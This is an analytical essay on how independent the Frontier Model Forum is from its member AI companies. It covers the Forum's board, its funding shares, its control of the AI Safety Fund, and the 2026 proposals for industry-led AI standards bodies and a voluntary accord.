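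Four of the six directors whom the Frontier Model Forum listed at the end of 2025 work in policy or public affairs: Michael Sellitto at Anthropic, Owen Larter at Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina at Meta and Sasha Baker at OpenAI. A critic could reasonably doubt that people who manage a company's relations with governments will press that company to accept stricter rules. But the directors may have little to do with the details of what the Forum writes. The return lists one hour of work a week for each company director and 40 for Meserole, so the staff and the experts in the working groups presumably make most of those choices.

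In 2023, the founders promised an advisory board that, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, would have given outsiders a say in its strategy and priorities. Neither the 2025 annual report nor the Forum's current account of its governance mentions the board. Although advisers could not have outvoted the companies, they could have objected to a weak agenda before it was final.

The Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy. Every director must sign a statement each year agreeing to follow it, and some people must also disclose financial interests and family ties. The policy helps if, for example, a director owns part of a firm the Forum is about to hire. It does little about the conflict that critics have in mind, because a director whom Meta appoints is supposed to represent Meta. The Forum also reported that it had no whistleblower policy in its first year. Tax law does not require one,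 and the Forum was still writing its basic policies then, so it may have adopted one since.

### What a smaller share of the dues changes

If every member pays the same, each founder's share of the dues fell from 25% to about 17% when Amazon and Meta joined, so a company that threatens to leave now puts a smaller part of the budget at risk.

Adding Amazon and Meta made the Forum only slightly less dependent on any one member, because it had not relied heavily on any single founder's money. If each member pays the estimated $500,000 a year, losing one of the four founders would have left the Forum with $1.5 million, well above the roughly $1 million it spent in its first year. Losing one of six members would leave it with $2.5 million, though its spending has probably risen too.

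The larger membership has a less certain effect on the board's decisions, because the return does not give the voting rule. If a simple majority of the company directors decides, two of them could deadlock a board of four, but it takes three to deadlock a board of six. If the directors work by consensus, each new member adds a possible veto, and the Forum's guidance may move towards whatever the most reluctant company will accept.

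Industry paid all of the Forum's dues both before and after Amazon and Meta joined. That matters wherever the companies want the same thing. They compete on products, but all of them would benefit from cheaper tests and from having to disclose less. One example is the Forum's brief on how widely to share the results of biosafety evaluations. There are strong safety reasons for secrecy about biological weapons, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep bad results private, and a reader of the brief cannot tell how much each influenced it. External biosafety experts took part in the working group behind the brief, which is some protection. A seventh company paying dues would add no further protection, since it would have the same interest in secrecy as the other six.

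### Investments between members

Even the first gain is smaller if some members have a stake in others. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Meta is the only one of the six members outside these two groups.

The effective number of funders, a standard measure of concentration, shows how much this could matter. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share, so four equal funders give 4 and six give 6. If companies with investment ties count as a single funder, there were two groups before the expansion, Google with Anthropic and Microsoft with OpenAI. Each paid half, so the effective number was 2. Afterwards, Amazon, Google and Anthropic together paid half, Microsoft and OpenAI a third, and Meta a sixth, which raised the effective number only to about 2.6.

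| If all members pay equal dues | Four members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's share of dues | 25% | About 17% |
| Industry's share of dues | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of funders, ignoring investments | 4 | 6 |
| Effective number, counting linked firms as one | 2 | About 2.6 |

On this reading, the group around Anthropic supplied half the dues both before and after Amazon joined, so Amazon's arrival did not dilute the group's share, and only Meta made the Forum's funding more diverse.

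But counting linked companies as one funder is an extreme assumption. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, Amazon and Google are rivals in cloud computing, and a minority investor does not choose the person Anthropic sends to the Forum's board. The investments should matter most when a proposal would cost Anthropic or OpenAI a lot of revenue, because their investors would then lose money too. On most other questions, six is probably more accurate than 2.6. The return reports no business relationships between directors, but that question covers the directors' own dealings, not their employers' investments.

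### No lobbying and no power to regulate

The Frontier Model Forum answers part of the objection by saying that it does not lobby. The "yes" in the "subject to proxy tax" field of Siviq's copy of the tax data does not contradict this. The proxy tax is a charge on dues that an association spends on lobbying, but the underlying question is only whether the organisation is of a type that collects membership dues, so a trade association that did no lobbying would give the same answer.

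The Forum's independence also matters less than a regulator's would, because the Forum claims no regulatory power. It cannot fine a company, license a model or stop a release, so it cannot let a member off lightly as a captured regulator could.

Industry funding matters because the Forum's mandate includes supporting the development of standards. If a government adopts a threshold that six companies agreed on among themselves, those companies have influenced the rule without any lobbying. Officials can allow for this because the Forum is open about who funds it, but they need enough expertise of their own to judge whether the threshold is too lenient, and much of that expertise is inside the companies.

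### Direct control of the AI Safety Fund

Board control became more important in 2025, when the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund from the Meridian Institute. The fund pays outside researchers to look for dangers in frontier models, including models made by the Forum's members. A funder's influence could therefore do more harm there than in a brief that openly presents the industry's view.

Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund had written rules for awarding grants. In its November 2024 call for cybersecurity research, the fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. None of the selection criteria favoured results that would please the companies. Evaluators were to judge proposals on their likely impact, feasibility and relevance, the team's qualifications,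 plans for peer review, ethics, equity, and how openly the team would release its work.

Independent management did not remove every restriction convenient to developers. The cybersecurity call required projects to focus on frontier models and "their deployed versions", much as the first round had. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call also allowed work on applications of the models and on specialised tools for biological design.

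The Forum's current page on the fund gives no rules for choosing grantees and does not repeat the promise about critical views. The Forum described the selection of the second round as a "rigorous review process", but that round is a poor test of the new arrangement. Proposals were due on 20 January 2025, months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have done much of the reviewing under the old rules. Grants that the Forum solicits and selects by itself will be better evidence.

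The reason given for the transfer will not reassure critics. According to an unofficial copy of a notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, the Forum offered a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could align research spending with emerging safety priorities. That connection is useful because developers know which risks they are starting to see and can help researchers study them. But a researcher who plans to publish something damaging about a member's model now has to apply to an organisation that the member helps to oversee.

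The transfer also gave Amazon and Meta some authority over money that neither is listed as having given, while the philanthropic donors appoint no directors. This could matter, for example, for the biosecurity call, which invited research on how to stop users from removing the safeguards of open-weight models. Meta has released such models and has an obvious interest in the findings. Its board seat gives it an opportunity to influence which projects the fund supports, though that does not mean it has done so.

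The Forum has shown that it can hand a sensitive decision to outsiders. In June 2025 it described an uplift study of novices doing advanced laboratory biology. An independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. How much protection this gives depends on who chooses the experts. The Forum could use a similar panel to choose grantees.

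### The 2026 dispute over self-regulation

In September 2026 a much larger argument broke out over whether AI companies should police themselves. Though it was not about the Forum, it raised the same question of whether a safety body can be independent of the companies that pay for it.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called in July for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would have to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

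Hassabis is probably right about the cost, since the Forum's $3 million a year would pay for only a small part of testing every leading model. But the companies that fund the testing need not also be in charge of it. Brokers pay for FINRA, yet the law requires most of them to belong to it, a government agency supervises it, and people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board. FINRA can also fine or expel firms. This comparison suggests that the Forum's independence is limited more by who appoints its directors than by who funds it. Adding outside directors would probably increase its independence more than collecting dues from another company would.

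On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. His charge suggests that companies might write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals, whereas critics of the Forum's independence usually fear rules that are too weak. Adding smaller companies to the Forum could help with the problem Gomez raised, but Amazon and Meta are among the largest in the world.

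Nick Clegg also criticised self-regulation that month, a little over two years after he had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum as a Meta executive. He said at a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September that AI labs could not "carry on marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release. This can be consistent with his earlier support, since someone can think a voluntary forum is worth joining but no substitute for common rules. Clegg had also left Meta at the start of 2025, and he told the interviewer that he did not speak for it.

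In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under the White House. A body can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies, so replacing industry money with public money would not by itself make the Forum independent.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

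Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the Forum's founders, had begun discussing a new AI safety standards body before 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on the body three days later.

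On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan wrote that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

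The authority would set voluntary safety and security standards, support outside tests of models before deployment, regulate how companies report incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of the plan. The companies were still discussing whether the authority would test models itself. Without a government supervisor or compulsory membership, it would lack two of the features that distinguish FINRA from an industry club. As of 28 September, Stan reported, the companies had not specified what enforcement powers it would have.

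The roles of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Forum are also unsettled. Sina reported that the companies were still discussing who would belong and how the authority would divide its work with existing safety bodies. The Information tagged its article with both Meta and the Forum, so each may have some part in the story. In Amsterdam, Clegg's interviewer mentioned reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed back on a proposed standards body of this kind. If those reports are right, the three founders may find it easier to proceed on their own than to win over all six Forum members.

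The plan is weak evidence that the Forum has failed, because the Forum never claimed to certify auditors or set standards for tests, and companies could belong to both bodies. They might keep the Forum for exchanging warnings and drafting technical guidance, and use the authority to check whether they follow the standards, or they might decide that paying for both is wasteful.

On 29 September President Trump announced a separate voluntary accord with some of the same companies. He called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Zuckerberg said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,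 OpenAI and xAI. All but Nvidia and xAI belong to the Forum. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, are not on that list.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. External auditors could supply some of the independence the Forum's board lacks, provided the companies cannot replace an auditor whose findings they dislike.
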